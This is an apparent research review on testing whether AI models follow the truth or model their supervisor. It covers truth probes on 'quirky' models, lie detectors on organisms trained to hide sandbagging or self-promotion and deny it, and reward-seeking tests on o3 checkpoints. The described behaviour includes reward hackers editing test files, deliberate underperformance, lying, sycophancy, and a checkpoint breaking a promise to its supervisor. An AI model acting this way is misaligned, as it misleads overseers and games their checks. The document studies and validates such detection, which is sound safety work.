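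A supervisor might reject the correct sum 4,812 + 3,759 = 8,571. A probe that follows the truth would then give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0, while one that follows the supervisor would give *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1. Both get the best possible score, zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rule that divides questions into two groups. Their proof doesn't show which rule training will find, or whether a simple probe can express it.

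They expect more elaborate consistency checks to have similar problems, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which may be just as consistent as its own knowledge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses a stricter criterion. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a model can predict from one another and that obey simple logical rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a problem can't both be true. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

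The supervisor's labels for the sums would satisfy ICM's logical rule too, because she accepts only one total for each sum. A model that had noticed her mistake could also predict each of her labels from the others. ICM might still choose the correct labels if arithmetic comes more naturally to the model than her mistake, but this would depend on the model and the task. In a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible, the preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Prompting with self-labelled examples, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, was among the methods that followed political leaning on LIAR.

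Training a model to be more consistent can strengthen a flaw. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several samples or different wordings of a prompt. They gave each of 108 model organisms one of four flaws and compared how often the flaw appeared before and after consistency training. The last column of the table covers one of these methods, which trains a model's activations to be the same whether or not the prompt contains a cue that triggers the flaw.

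| Flaw | Runs in which it became rarer, all methods | Average change with activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% | +18.8 points |

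Sycophancy is the closest of these to supervisor-modelling. Africa and Mani produced it by training models on examples in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed the answer. The user was always right in training, so a model could learn either to confirm correct answers or to agree with the user. The models went on to agree with users who were wrong, and consistency training usually made them do so more often.

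Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a stable behavior, while reward hacking takes many different forms. In support, they found that the answers of an 8B and a 70B model to the same prompts diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy may also be limited to certain models, since it averaged 19.8 points in the original Llama models they compared but was close to zero in the versions trained to follow instructions.

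One of their controls shows that selecting for consistency doesn't account for all of the improvements. They trained some models on one self-generated answer per prompt, without selecting for consistency. Reward hacking still fell by an average of 7.1 points and became rarer in 70% of runs. Sycophancy hardly changed, which suggests that selecting or revising answers is what makes it worse.

Before using a criterion like consistency or confidence, researchers should apply it to both reference students. If both satisfy it, the criterion doesn't distinguish them. Researchers who train for consistency can also start from a supervisor-modelling student and check whether the training makes it repeat more or fewer of the supervisor's errors.

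### Answer keys and judges that share the supervisor's errors

Divergence items are useful only if the answer key is right. Suppose the key for the earlier 1,000-item test repeats the supervisor's error on 100 of the 200 divergence items.

| Student | Right on the other 800 items | Marked right on 100 divergence items with a correct key | Marked right on 100 with a wrong key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
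| Supervisor-modelling | 776 | 5 | 95 | 876 |
| Intent-following | 776 | 90 | 10 | 876 |

The two students get the same score. If the key shared more than half of the supervisor's errors, the supervisor-modelling student would do better.

This is a realistic concern when a language model marks the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 exam questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained part of this correlation, but after adjusting for them it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

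One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have a fixed answer key, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate, scoring 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

Wen and colleagues' study of ICM shows how easily a model trained on another model's labels can end up being scored by a related model. They trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one on labels from ICM and the other on human labels. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave the two similar scores on average. If the Opus reward model shares some of Sonnet's preferences, its scores may be biased towards the assistant trained on Sonnet's own labels. There is no direct evidence of this bias, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

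Another of their tests largely avoids this problem. The model had to predict which of two blog posts a man had written, and the answer key came from the bloggers' self-reported gender rather than a related model's opinions. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

An intent experiment that needs a model as judge should include items whose answers the researchers have computed or planted. The judge can then mark both reference students on these items without knowing which is which. If it doesn't give the intent-following student clearly higher marks, its marks for other students aren't reliable. Choosing a judge from another developer may help, though less so as leading models' mistakes become more alike.

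### Comparing two training methods without controls

Researchers who have no controls might reply that they only want to know which of two training methods is better, and that a test equally flawed for both should still compare them fairly.

This is correct under certain conditions. Let *q* be the share of a method's students that model their supervisor, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of students that pass is (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *qm*. If *m* and *f* are the same for methods A and B, the difference between their pass rates is

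$$\text{pass}_A - \text{pass}_B = (q_B - q_A)(1 - f - m)$$

As long as the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to less than 100%, the method that produces fewer supervisor-modelling students will, on average, have the higher pass rate. If the miss rate is 60%, the false alarm rate is 5%, and 20% of method A's students and 60% of method B's model their supervisor, then 88% of A's students pass and 74% of B's do. The methods are in the right order, but the test shows a difference of 14 percentage points when the real one is 40.

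The ranking of the methods can reverse if the test's miss rate differs between them. Suppose B's supervisor-modelling students are selective, so the test misses 95% of them. B's pass rate rises to 95%, and B looks better than A even though it produces three times as many supervisor-modelling students.

The evidence suggests that this condition often fails. The Qwen judge was biased towards one of the two models it was comparing. In the regression example, changing the student's penalty produced a gain without changing the sign of any answer. Africa and Mani's results also show that ranking methods on a single test can be misleading. Activation training reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points, compared with 7.1 for training a model on its own unselected answers. But activation training increased sycophancy by 18.8 points, while the simpler method barely changed it.

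To check that the error rates are equal, researchers would have to run positive controls by building supervisor-modelling students with each method and comparing how many pass. Without these controls, researchers can still make a narrower comparison on divergence items with computed answers. If one method's students repeat fewer of the supervisor's exact errors and get more of those items right, the method is better at avoiding those errors, but it may not be better at avoiding errors that the items don't cover.

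## Controls for tests that read a student's internal activations

If experimenters don't know the answer to an item, they can't tell from a student's answer whether it is modelling its supervisor. A test that reads the student's activations might still work. The usual tool is a probe, which takes the numbers *h* that make up the student's internal state at one point in its computation, weights and adds them, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

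$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on items they can answer, such as small sums, and then apply the probe to large sums. Suppose the student labels 4,812 + 3,759 = 8,571 false, but the probe gives a 95% probability that it is true. The student may know the right answer but be giving the supervisor's instead. A student that can't add might also answer "false", but the probe should find no knowledge of the correct total in that student's activations.

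A probe that agrees with the student is harder to interpret. The student may believe its answer, or the probe may have learned to predict what the student will say. On small sums, the student's answer is the true one, so training on them can't teach the probe to tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues' reporter has the same problem. The positive control for a probe is therefore a student that is known to have the right answer but gives the supervisor's answer instead.

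### Two students in one network

Mallen and colleagues built such students in 2023 and revised the study in 2024. They finetuned eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes systematic errors when it contains "Bob".

In the addition task, the prompt contains a sum followed by one of the names. Bob makes the same leading-digit mistake as the supervisor in the opening example, but on sums of every size, so he accepts 14 + 23 = 47.

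The same weights produce both reference students, as in Harris and colleagues' models, so the students cannot differ in general ability. The researchers also have the correct answer and Bob's answer for every item, so they can check which one a probe's output matches.

### From Alice's easy sums to Bob's hard ones

Mallen and colleagues ranked the sums by their smaller number and called the lowest quarter easy and the highest quarter hard. Their main experiment had three steps.

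1. They trained a probe on easy sums that followed Alice's name, using the correct labels.
2. Without further training, they applied it to hard sums that followed Bob's name.
3. They scored its output against the correct answers.

This imitates the situation of people who can check a model only on easy items, where it behaves well. On items where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that perfectly tracks the truth would have an AUROC of 1, and one that perfectly predicts the model's output would have an AUROC of 0.

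The result depended on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked Bob's answers. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC on Alice's easy items was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. If the best layer reached 0.90, for example, any layer at 0.88 or higher would qualify. This rule doesn't use Bob's items, so researchers could apply it to a student of unknown type. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in these same models, so the results may look slightly better than they should.

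The reported PGR used probes in place of students. The floor was the performance of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was the performance of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

| Probe | PGR from Alice to Bob | PGR from Alice's easy items to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.68 |
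| CCS, which uses no labels | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CCS trained on all items, including Bob's | not applicable | 0.15 |

The best probe read the model's activations twice for each item, once with "True" added to the prompt and once with "False". On Bob's hard items, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling.

A probe trained directly on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the gap, so the knowledge was still there and most of the shortfall came from the transfer. Anyone who uses such a student as a positive control should run this check first, because if even a directly trained probe fails, the student may lack the knowledge the test is supposed to find.

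The unsupervised methods were much weaker. Since they need no labels, people would want to train them on all the items, but including Bob's made them worse. Scores fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and from 0.54 to 0.36 for a similar method based on PCA. The methods may have picked up a feature more prominent than the truth, as happened with the random words in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. CCS was also sensitive to wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, varying the phrasing of the prompts lowered CCS's PGR from 0.67 to −0.01, but lowered the best supervised probe's only from 0.87 to 0.83.

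One advantage of unsupervised probes was that their accuracy on Alice's easy items, which they were trained on, was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's hard ones. Supervised probes were less predictable, and some that were accurate on Alice's items reproduced Bob's errors. A high score on trusted items is therefore not enough to validate a supervised probe.

### Two datasets with almost no gap

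For two of the 12 datasets, the PGR values are meaningless. In one, the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, and Bob says yes if it is the region's most populous city. In the other, the question is who wrote a book, and Bob checks only the author's first name. On the book dataset, the PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38, depending on the probe.

The cause is the small gap between floor and ceiling, which made the PGR erratic in the earlier example about capital cities. The gap there was 0.04, so an error of 0.01 in a probe's AUROC changes its PGR by about 0.25. On the authors dataset, the floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, so the gap is less than 0.01 and the same error changes the PGR by more than 1. Mallen and colleagues made their overall figures less sensitive to such errors by averaging the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the PGR.

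They attribute the missing gap to the difficulty of teaching the models Bob's errors on these questions. Models that haven't learned the errors can't serve as positive controls. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose had the same trouble when they repeated the finetuning for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Neither of their two models learned to answer the "authors" questions differently for Bob, and the researchers set out to exclude such cases.

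### Detecting unusual activations

Anomaly detection tries to establish whether a student's activations on a new item resemble those on trusted items, without working out which answer is true. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list *x*. They calculated the average *μ* and covariance *Σ* of these lists on Alice's easy items, and then measured how far each new item was from that pattern:

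$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

The best versions of this distance separated Bob's hard items from Alice's hard items with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had no examples of either in training. On most datasets where the models had clearly learned Bob's errors, the separation was almost perfect.

But every trusted item contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues tested for this by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted items used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 others from each group. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition (addition where totals wrap around at 113).

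With the new names, a detector that measured the same kind of distance directly on activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection remained good on arithmetic but was close to chance on average for questions about whether a product review was positive or negative, even though the models had learned to answer those questions differently for the two groups of names. No detector worked on every model and task.

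Changing the names may not have removed the shortcut completely. The models had seen all 32 names during finetuning and had to sort them into two groups, so a detector could still be responding to the group. Two results suggest this. Detectors did about as well on items where Alice and Bob agree as on items where they disagree. They also did well on modular addition with Mistral 7B, although that model hardly behaved differently for the two groups.

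A detector may be working properly when it responds to items the supervisor gets right, because a student can be modelling her there too. But it is hard to tell supervisor-modelling from harmless novelty. Researchers could add a third group of names that triggers an irrelevant habit, such as answering in capital letters, while the model still judges sums correctly. This would be a negative control, like the benign models with odd habits in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game.

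Running several detectors wouldn't solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between detectors that used activations in different ways, so agreement among them adds little evidence.

The name shortcut is less of a concern for the truth probes, because they had to separate true items from false ones and the name in the prompt doesn't indicate which items are true.

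### What the quirky models leave out

In the quirky models, a keyword determines which kind of answer the model gives. An ordinary student has no such keyword, and it may model its supervisor in every context. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a method that doesn't track the truth, and that the difference would show only on items people can't check.

The student in the opening example might predict the supervisor's verdict on both small sums, where she is always right, and large ones. A probe trained on the small sums could learn to read the predicted verdict, because the student computes it for every item. With the quirky models, the probe learns from contexts in which the network answers truthfully, so it has a better chance of finding the truth.

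Training also supplied the correct answers, because half the design teaches the model to judge items correctly for Alice, including hard ones. This may have created or strengthened the knowledge that the probes later found in Bob's contexts. A student in an intent experiment would see only the supervisor's labels for those items, so the 75% figure may overestimate how well probes would work on that student.

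Researchers could measure the effect by training a second set of students from a base model that can already add. These students would learn the supervisor's labels for large sums and never see a correct one. If the same probes did much worse on these students, the difference would show how much the results depend on Alice's half of the training.

### Checking that a student believes the answer it withholds

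A student that gives the supervisor's wrong answers may have come to believe them, or it may have learned to give them by reflex, with no view about what is true. In either case, a lie detector that finds no conflict between what the student says and what it believes hasn't missed a lie. To estimate a detector's miss rate, researchers first have to establish what the student believes.

*Did you lie?*, a June 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven families of published model organisms, including those in *AuditBench*. The researchers therefore built 13 of their own from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters. Some invented academic citations or promoted themselves over competing models. Others held a fixed belief that the user was male or female, or deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. All of them denied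 this when asked.

The researchers first wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) describing the hidden behaviour. They collected the model's responses under this prompt and had another model make small corrections to them. They then removed the prompt and finetuned the model on the responses, so that it behaved the same way without instructions.

The organisms reasoned in writing before they answered, and this reasoning was the main evidence of belief. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning contained a clear sign of the belief that the answer denied. However, they had trained the organisms on examples of such reasoning, so an organism might reproduce the words without holding the belief.

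They tested for this with new tasks that depended on the belief indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On average, the Qwen 3.5 organisms behaved in line with their trained belief in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 organisms did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as job-interview puzzles. An organism could often give an acceptable answer without using the belief, so a result below 100% isn't necessarily a failure.

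Seven behaviours on two base models would have given 14 organisms, but the researchers excluded one Qwen 3.5 variant because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. The results therefore cover only students that lied reliably.

The method is somewhat circular because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only lies that some method already reveals. A student that never revealed its true belief would be the hardest to catch, but it couldn't be used as a control.

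### Prompted and trained lying

*Did you lie?* compared four detectors on these organisms and on models simply instructed to lie about trivia. For the instructed models, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels as honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

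| Detector | Evidence it uses | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The model's written reasoning and its answer | about 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | Activations during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

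Every detector worked on prompted lying, but only the judge also worked well on trained lying. The judge's score is partly due to the verification, which kept lies that were visible in the reasoning the judge read.

The Apollo probe failed partly because of where the researchers set its threshold. Its AUROC on the organisms was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses, and that threshold didn't carry over to the organisms. The threshold matters even when the model stays the same. When the researchers repeated an earlier evaluation of this probe and corrected the method for setting the threshold, the probe caught 73% of lies instead of 96%.

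The researchers tested whether finetuning had caused the drop by giving an unmodified model the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so finetuning seems to have caused its decline. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier stayed near chance, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of secret, however a model acquires it.

An intent experiment could easily have the same flaw. Telling a student to answer as its supervisor would is a simple way to produce a positive control, but if activation tests are less sensitive to trained students than to instructed ones, this control will underestimate the miss rate for trained students.

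All four detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between detector accuracy and an index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This trend covers only prompted lying. All the trained organisms had 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether trained lying also becomes easier to detect in more capable models.

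### Stronger probes and doubts about one control

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested a more powerful probe on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms and one organism of their own. The probe is a small neural network that reads several layers and many words at once. They trained it on about 150,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation.

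The probe had to distinguish an organism's false denials of its hidden goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. Its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at maths. The earlier failures therefore don't show that activations lack the necessary information. A chain-of-thought monitor again selected the lies, so the figures may not apply to students whose reasoning reveals nothing.

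A much simpler measure did just as well as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, so the extra information in the activations may have added little on these organisms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it, in which case its denial isn't a lie. This is compatible with the 94% result in *Did you lie?*, because the organism could think about underperforming while solving a problem but not while answering questions about itself. But if researchers can always decide after the probe misses that the control was invalid, no result will count against the probe.

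They looked for separate evidence, including from tools that describe a model's activations in words. They also put an example of the organism's bad maths into the conversation, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, though not conclusively, because the denial now contradicted something in the conversation, and the probe had mostly learned from falsehoods of that kind. Its score might have risen even if the organism had held the belief all along.

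Their own organism shows how a belief can depend on context. It steers business customers' questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but it behaves like the original model with free users. The probe caught 94% of its denials to business customers at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona serving free users "believes" it has no such goal. A selective student's beliefs might also depend on context, so researchers should run the probe in the contexts where they expect the student to model its supervisor.

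Another of their experiments comes closer to an intent test. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, and took that answer as its belief. They then added a hint, presented as coming from an answer key, that pointed to a different answer. The model followed the hint in some runs and kept its own answer in others, so the researchers could compare both outcomes on the same question with the same hint. A probe that only detected the hint would have scored no better than chance.

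The new probe and the simpler measure based on the models' own replies were both close to perfect on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. Detection was weakest on the two models that use the fewest parameters for each word. In an intent experiment, researchers could replace the answer key with the supervisor's verdict, then ask the same question ten times without the verdict to establish what the student believes. To also cover supervisor-modelling learned through training, they would need students that had learned to predict the supervisor's verdicts but still gave their own answers in some neutral setting.

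## Controls for tests that change a student's beliefs about its grader

Experimenters can change a student's belief and see whether its behaviour changes too, as in the earlier example of the supervisor who buys a calculator, instead of looking for the belief in the student's activations. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test of this kind. They tried it on models they had trained to please a known party and on models whose aims nobody knew.

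The test measures reward-seeking, which is how much a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores or monitors the model's answers, usually an automated program. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

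A model can score well through habits that involve no idea of a grader, so a high reward doesn't make it a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker resembles the student that predicts its supervisor's verdicts, while a model with such habits is more like the student that follows an error rule.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The test shows whose preference a model follows when its grader and another authority disagree. It has four steps.

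1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one programming style and, for example, users prefer the opposite. A language model expands the description into about 9,200 documents, such as news articles and company memos, half of them about each authority.
2. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
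3. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
4. They count how often each copy uses the style.

The result is a gap between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

*R* is the share of answers that use style *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the other authority. The first term comes from the copy that believes the grader prefers *f*, and the second from the copy that believes the reverse. If the style appears in 90% of the first copy's answers and 10% of the second's, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both authorities would have a gap near zero.

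Højmark and colleagues used three pairs of coding styles: list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. Neither style in a pair is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to please somebody. The authorities were the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least.

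A model that already uses a style 98% of the time has little room to use it more. When the researchers averaged over styles and tasks, they therefore measured the gap in log-odds, where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two shares:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI systems respond, so they contain no behaviour for a model to imitate. Anthropic has trained models on documents that do describe AI behaviour, set in a fictional world where its model Claude is driven to maximise reward.

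An earlier version of the test used documents about only one authority. It failed on models with known loyalties, which changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required list comprehensions, and it used them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. Without models whose loyalties were known, the researchers might have taken any shift towards the grader's preferred style as reward-seeking. They added a second authority so that models would have to choose between the two.

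Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to state the preferences in the prompt, although that would have taken much less work. The preferences are false and often implausible, so a model that reads them in a prompt may not believe them. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

### Organisms loyal to different authorities

For the validation, the researchers built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data, they gave the base model tasks in which these three authorities made conflicting requests, and a system prompt telling it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it obeyed and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal.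 Each organism was then finetuned on 6,600 to 7,000 of these runs.

The grader-pleasing organism is the positive control, and the other two organisms are negative controls. A test that always reported loyalty to the grader would give the right result for the positive control, but its wrong results for the negative controls would reveal the fault. Having two negative controls also helps to reveal a test that can detect only one kind of loyalty besides loyalty to the grader.

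Before training the organisms on the synthetic documents, the researchers checked each organism's loyalty by asking which authority it served and observing its choices in 54 new scenarios. The last column of the table gives the results of the test itself on four sets of programming tasks. On each set, the researchers compared the organism's target with each of the three other authorities and averaged each gap over the three styles, so each organism has 12 gaps.

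| Organism trained to please | Named its target when asked | Acted for its target in new scenarios | Gaps that favoured its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 99% | 67% | 12 of 12 |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% | 12 of 12 |
| Users | 82% | 72% | 9 of 12 |

On the simplest set, short Python exercises, every organism favoured its target in every comparison. For example, the grader-pleasing organism favoured the grader over users by 81 points on list comprehensions. Across all four sets, the organisms favoured their targets in 33 of 36 comparisons.

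All three errors were false alarms from the user-pleasing organism, which sided slightly with the grader on the other three sets of tasks. If a researcher had tested it as an unknown model on one of those sets, the result would have suggested that it slightly favoured its grader over its users.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the errors to the organism, not the test. The base model already favoured the grader, and it seemed to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. The user-pleasing organism also named its target less often than the others did. In the scenarios, however, it acted for its target at least as often as the others, so they give no sign that its loyalty was weaker. The researchers' explanation is plausible because the gap in the grader's favour shrank as they added training data during development. Testing a better-trained organism would show whether the gap disappears.

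Compared with the base model, the user-pleasing organism moved towards users on all four sets, even where the sign of its gap was wrong. The test is therefore better at showing that training has changed a model's loyalty than at showing which authority the model favours overall. Absolute gaps could also reflect accidental differences between the documents, which may make some authorities' preferences more believable than others'. Those differences can't as easily explain a change between two versions of one model given the same documents.

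The 36 gaps come from three organisms, so they aren't independent trials. A single success with a grader-pleasing organism is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. Every comparison also included the organism's own target, so the validation doesn't show what result the test gives when a model is loyal to neither authority.

The test also weakens the loyalty it is supposed to measure. After training on the documents, the organisms acted for their targets in 37% to 46% of the scenarios, compared with about 70% before. They still favoured their targets about three times as often as either of the other authorities. A student that only weakly models its supervisor might stop doing so during the test and so pass it.

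### Reward hackers from another organisation

Højmark and colleagues had used model organisms while designing the test, so its results on such organisms may overstate how well it works. A more independent check used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by changing the test files.

On the short Python exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward hacker. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b fits the Redwood researchers' separate impression that its reward hacker had absorbed its training more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5's.

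These models are less certain positive controls than the organism trained to please the grader, because they may have learned only a few tricks. But the synthetic documents never mentioned those tricks, and a habit of editing test files wouldn't explain why a model writes more list comprehensions when it believes the grader likes them. The larger gaps suggest that at least the gpt-oss-120b hacker had learned a broader tendency to satisfy its grader.

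The researchers also checked that the models still cheated after training on the documents. They gave the models tasks with one test that no honest program could pass. The gpt-oss-120b hacker passed that test 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model after the same training. The hacker now rarely edited the test file and instead wrote code that handled the impossible case separately. Counting only edited files would therefore have made it look as if the cheating had disappeared.

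The results were less consistent for Kimi K2.5. On one of the four sets of tasks, its gaps were small or negative and very uncertain, mainly because the model almost never wrote code that caught errors, regardless of the documents' content. With so few examples of that style, the test could hardly measure a preference for it.

### Applying the test to o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. This run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and the two versions of the documents.

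The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other authority was users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability that it had grown was close to 1 in all three cases. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. These gaps are useful controls because they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

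The increase was less clear on some tasks. On programming problems combined with ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%. The researchers don't know why, but the model may seek reward less on such tasks or be less likely to recall the documents' contents.

Another task tested honesty. The model could get permission to continue only by promising a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. One version of the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and leaders who insisted on honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

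| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in a second task, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint's honesty evidently depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

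The promise-breaking rates are harder to interpret individually. At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever authority was said to value it. At the late checkpoint, the rate stayed near its original level with one version (87%) and fell to 9% with the other, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents made the model more dishonest. A third copy of the model, trained on documents that discuss honesty and task completion without saying what anyone rewards, would help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the grader's preference.

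Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint recalled the documents better. It mentioned their contents more often in its reasoning, even in responses of similar length. When the researchers kept only responses that correctly recalled a preference, the overall gap still appeared to grow. But few responses from the early checkpoint qualified, and on some tasks none did.

Across four sets of tasks, the o3 checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences much more often than those of the other authorities, which hardly appeared. The second authority is meant to keep a model from assuming that users like whatever the grader likes. A model that doesn't think of the users' preference during the task may still assume this. But a reward-seeker might also ignore the users' preference because it doesn't care about it.

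The leadership-pleasing organism gives some support to the second possibility. After training on conflicting documents about the leadership and EU law, it correctly reported EU law's preference in only 27% of answers. When trained on the documents about EU law alone, it did so every time. A closer analysis of the answers after conflicting training found some in which the organism recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's anyway. Poor recall can therefore result from loyalty, although the organism more often confused who preferred what.

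### A version that passed its controls and still gave unclear results

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. To validate this version, they told the o3 checkpoints that their only objective was to please the grader, users or the leadership. The test correctly identified which one the checkpoints had been told to please, wherever the preferences appeared in the prompt.

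When the researchers removed these instructions, both the early and the late checkpoint still favoured the grader, but the late one didn't reliably do so more strongly. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five other tests without synthetic documents also gave mixed results on which checkpoint was more reward-seeking.

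A short label hinting at a hidden task reversed the result for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. Its gaps in the grader's favour were 19 and 40 points without the label and −9 and −5 with it. Some of its reasoning raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap. The late o3 checkpoint also reasoned more than the early one about being tested, though it rarely gave this as its reason for choosing against the grader.

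The instructed models were inadequate controls because they had an explicit order to follow. A model with no such order has to interpret the conflict itself, and it may conclude that the conflict is a test. To cover this case, the researchers would need a reward-seeking student that is also suspicious of unusual prompts.

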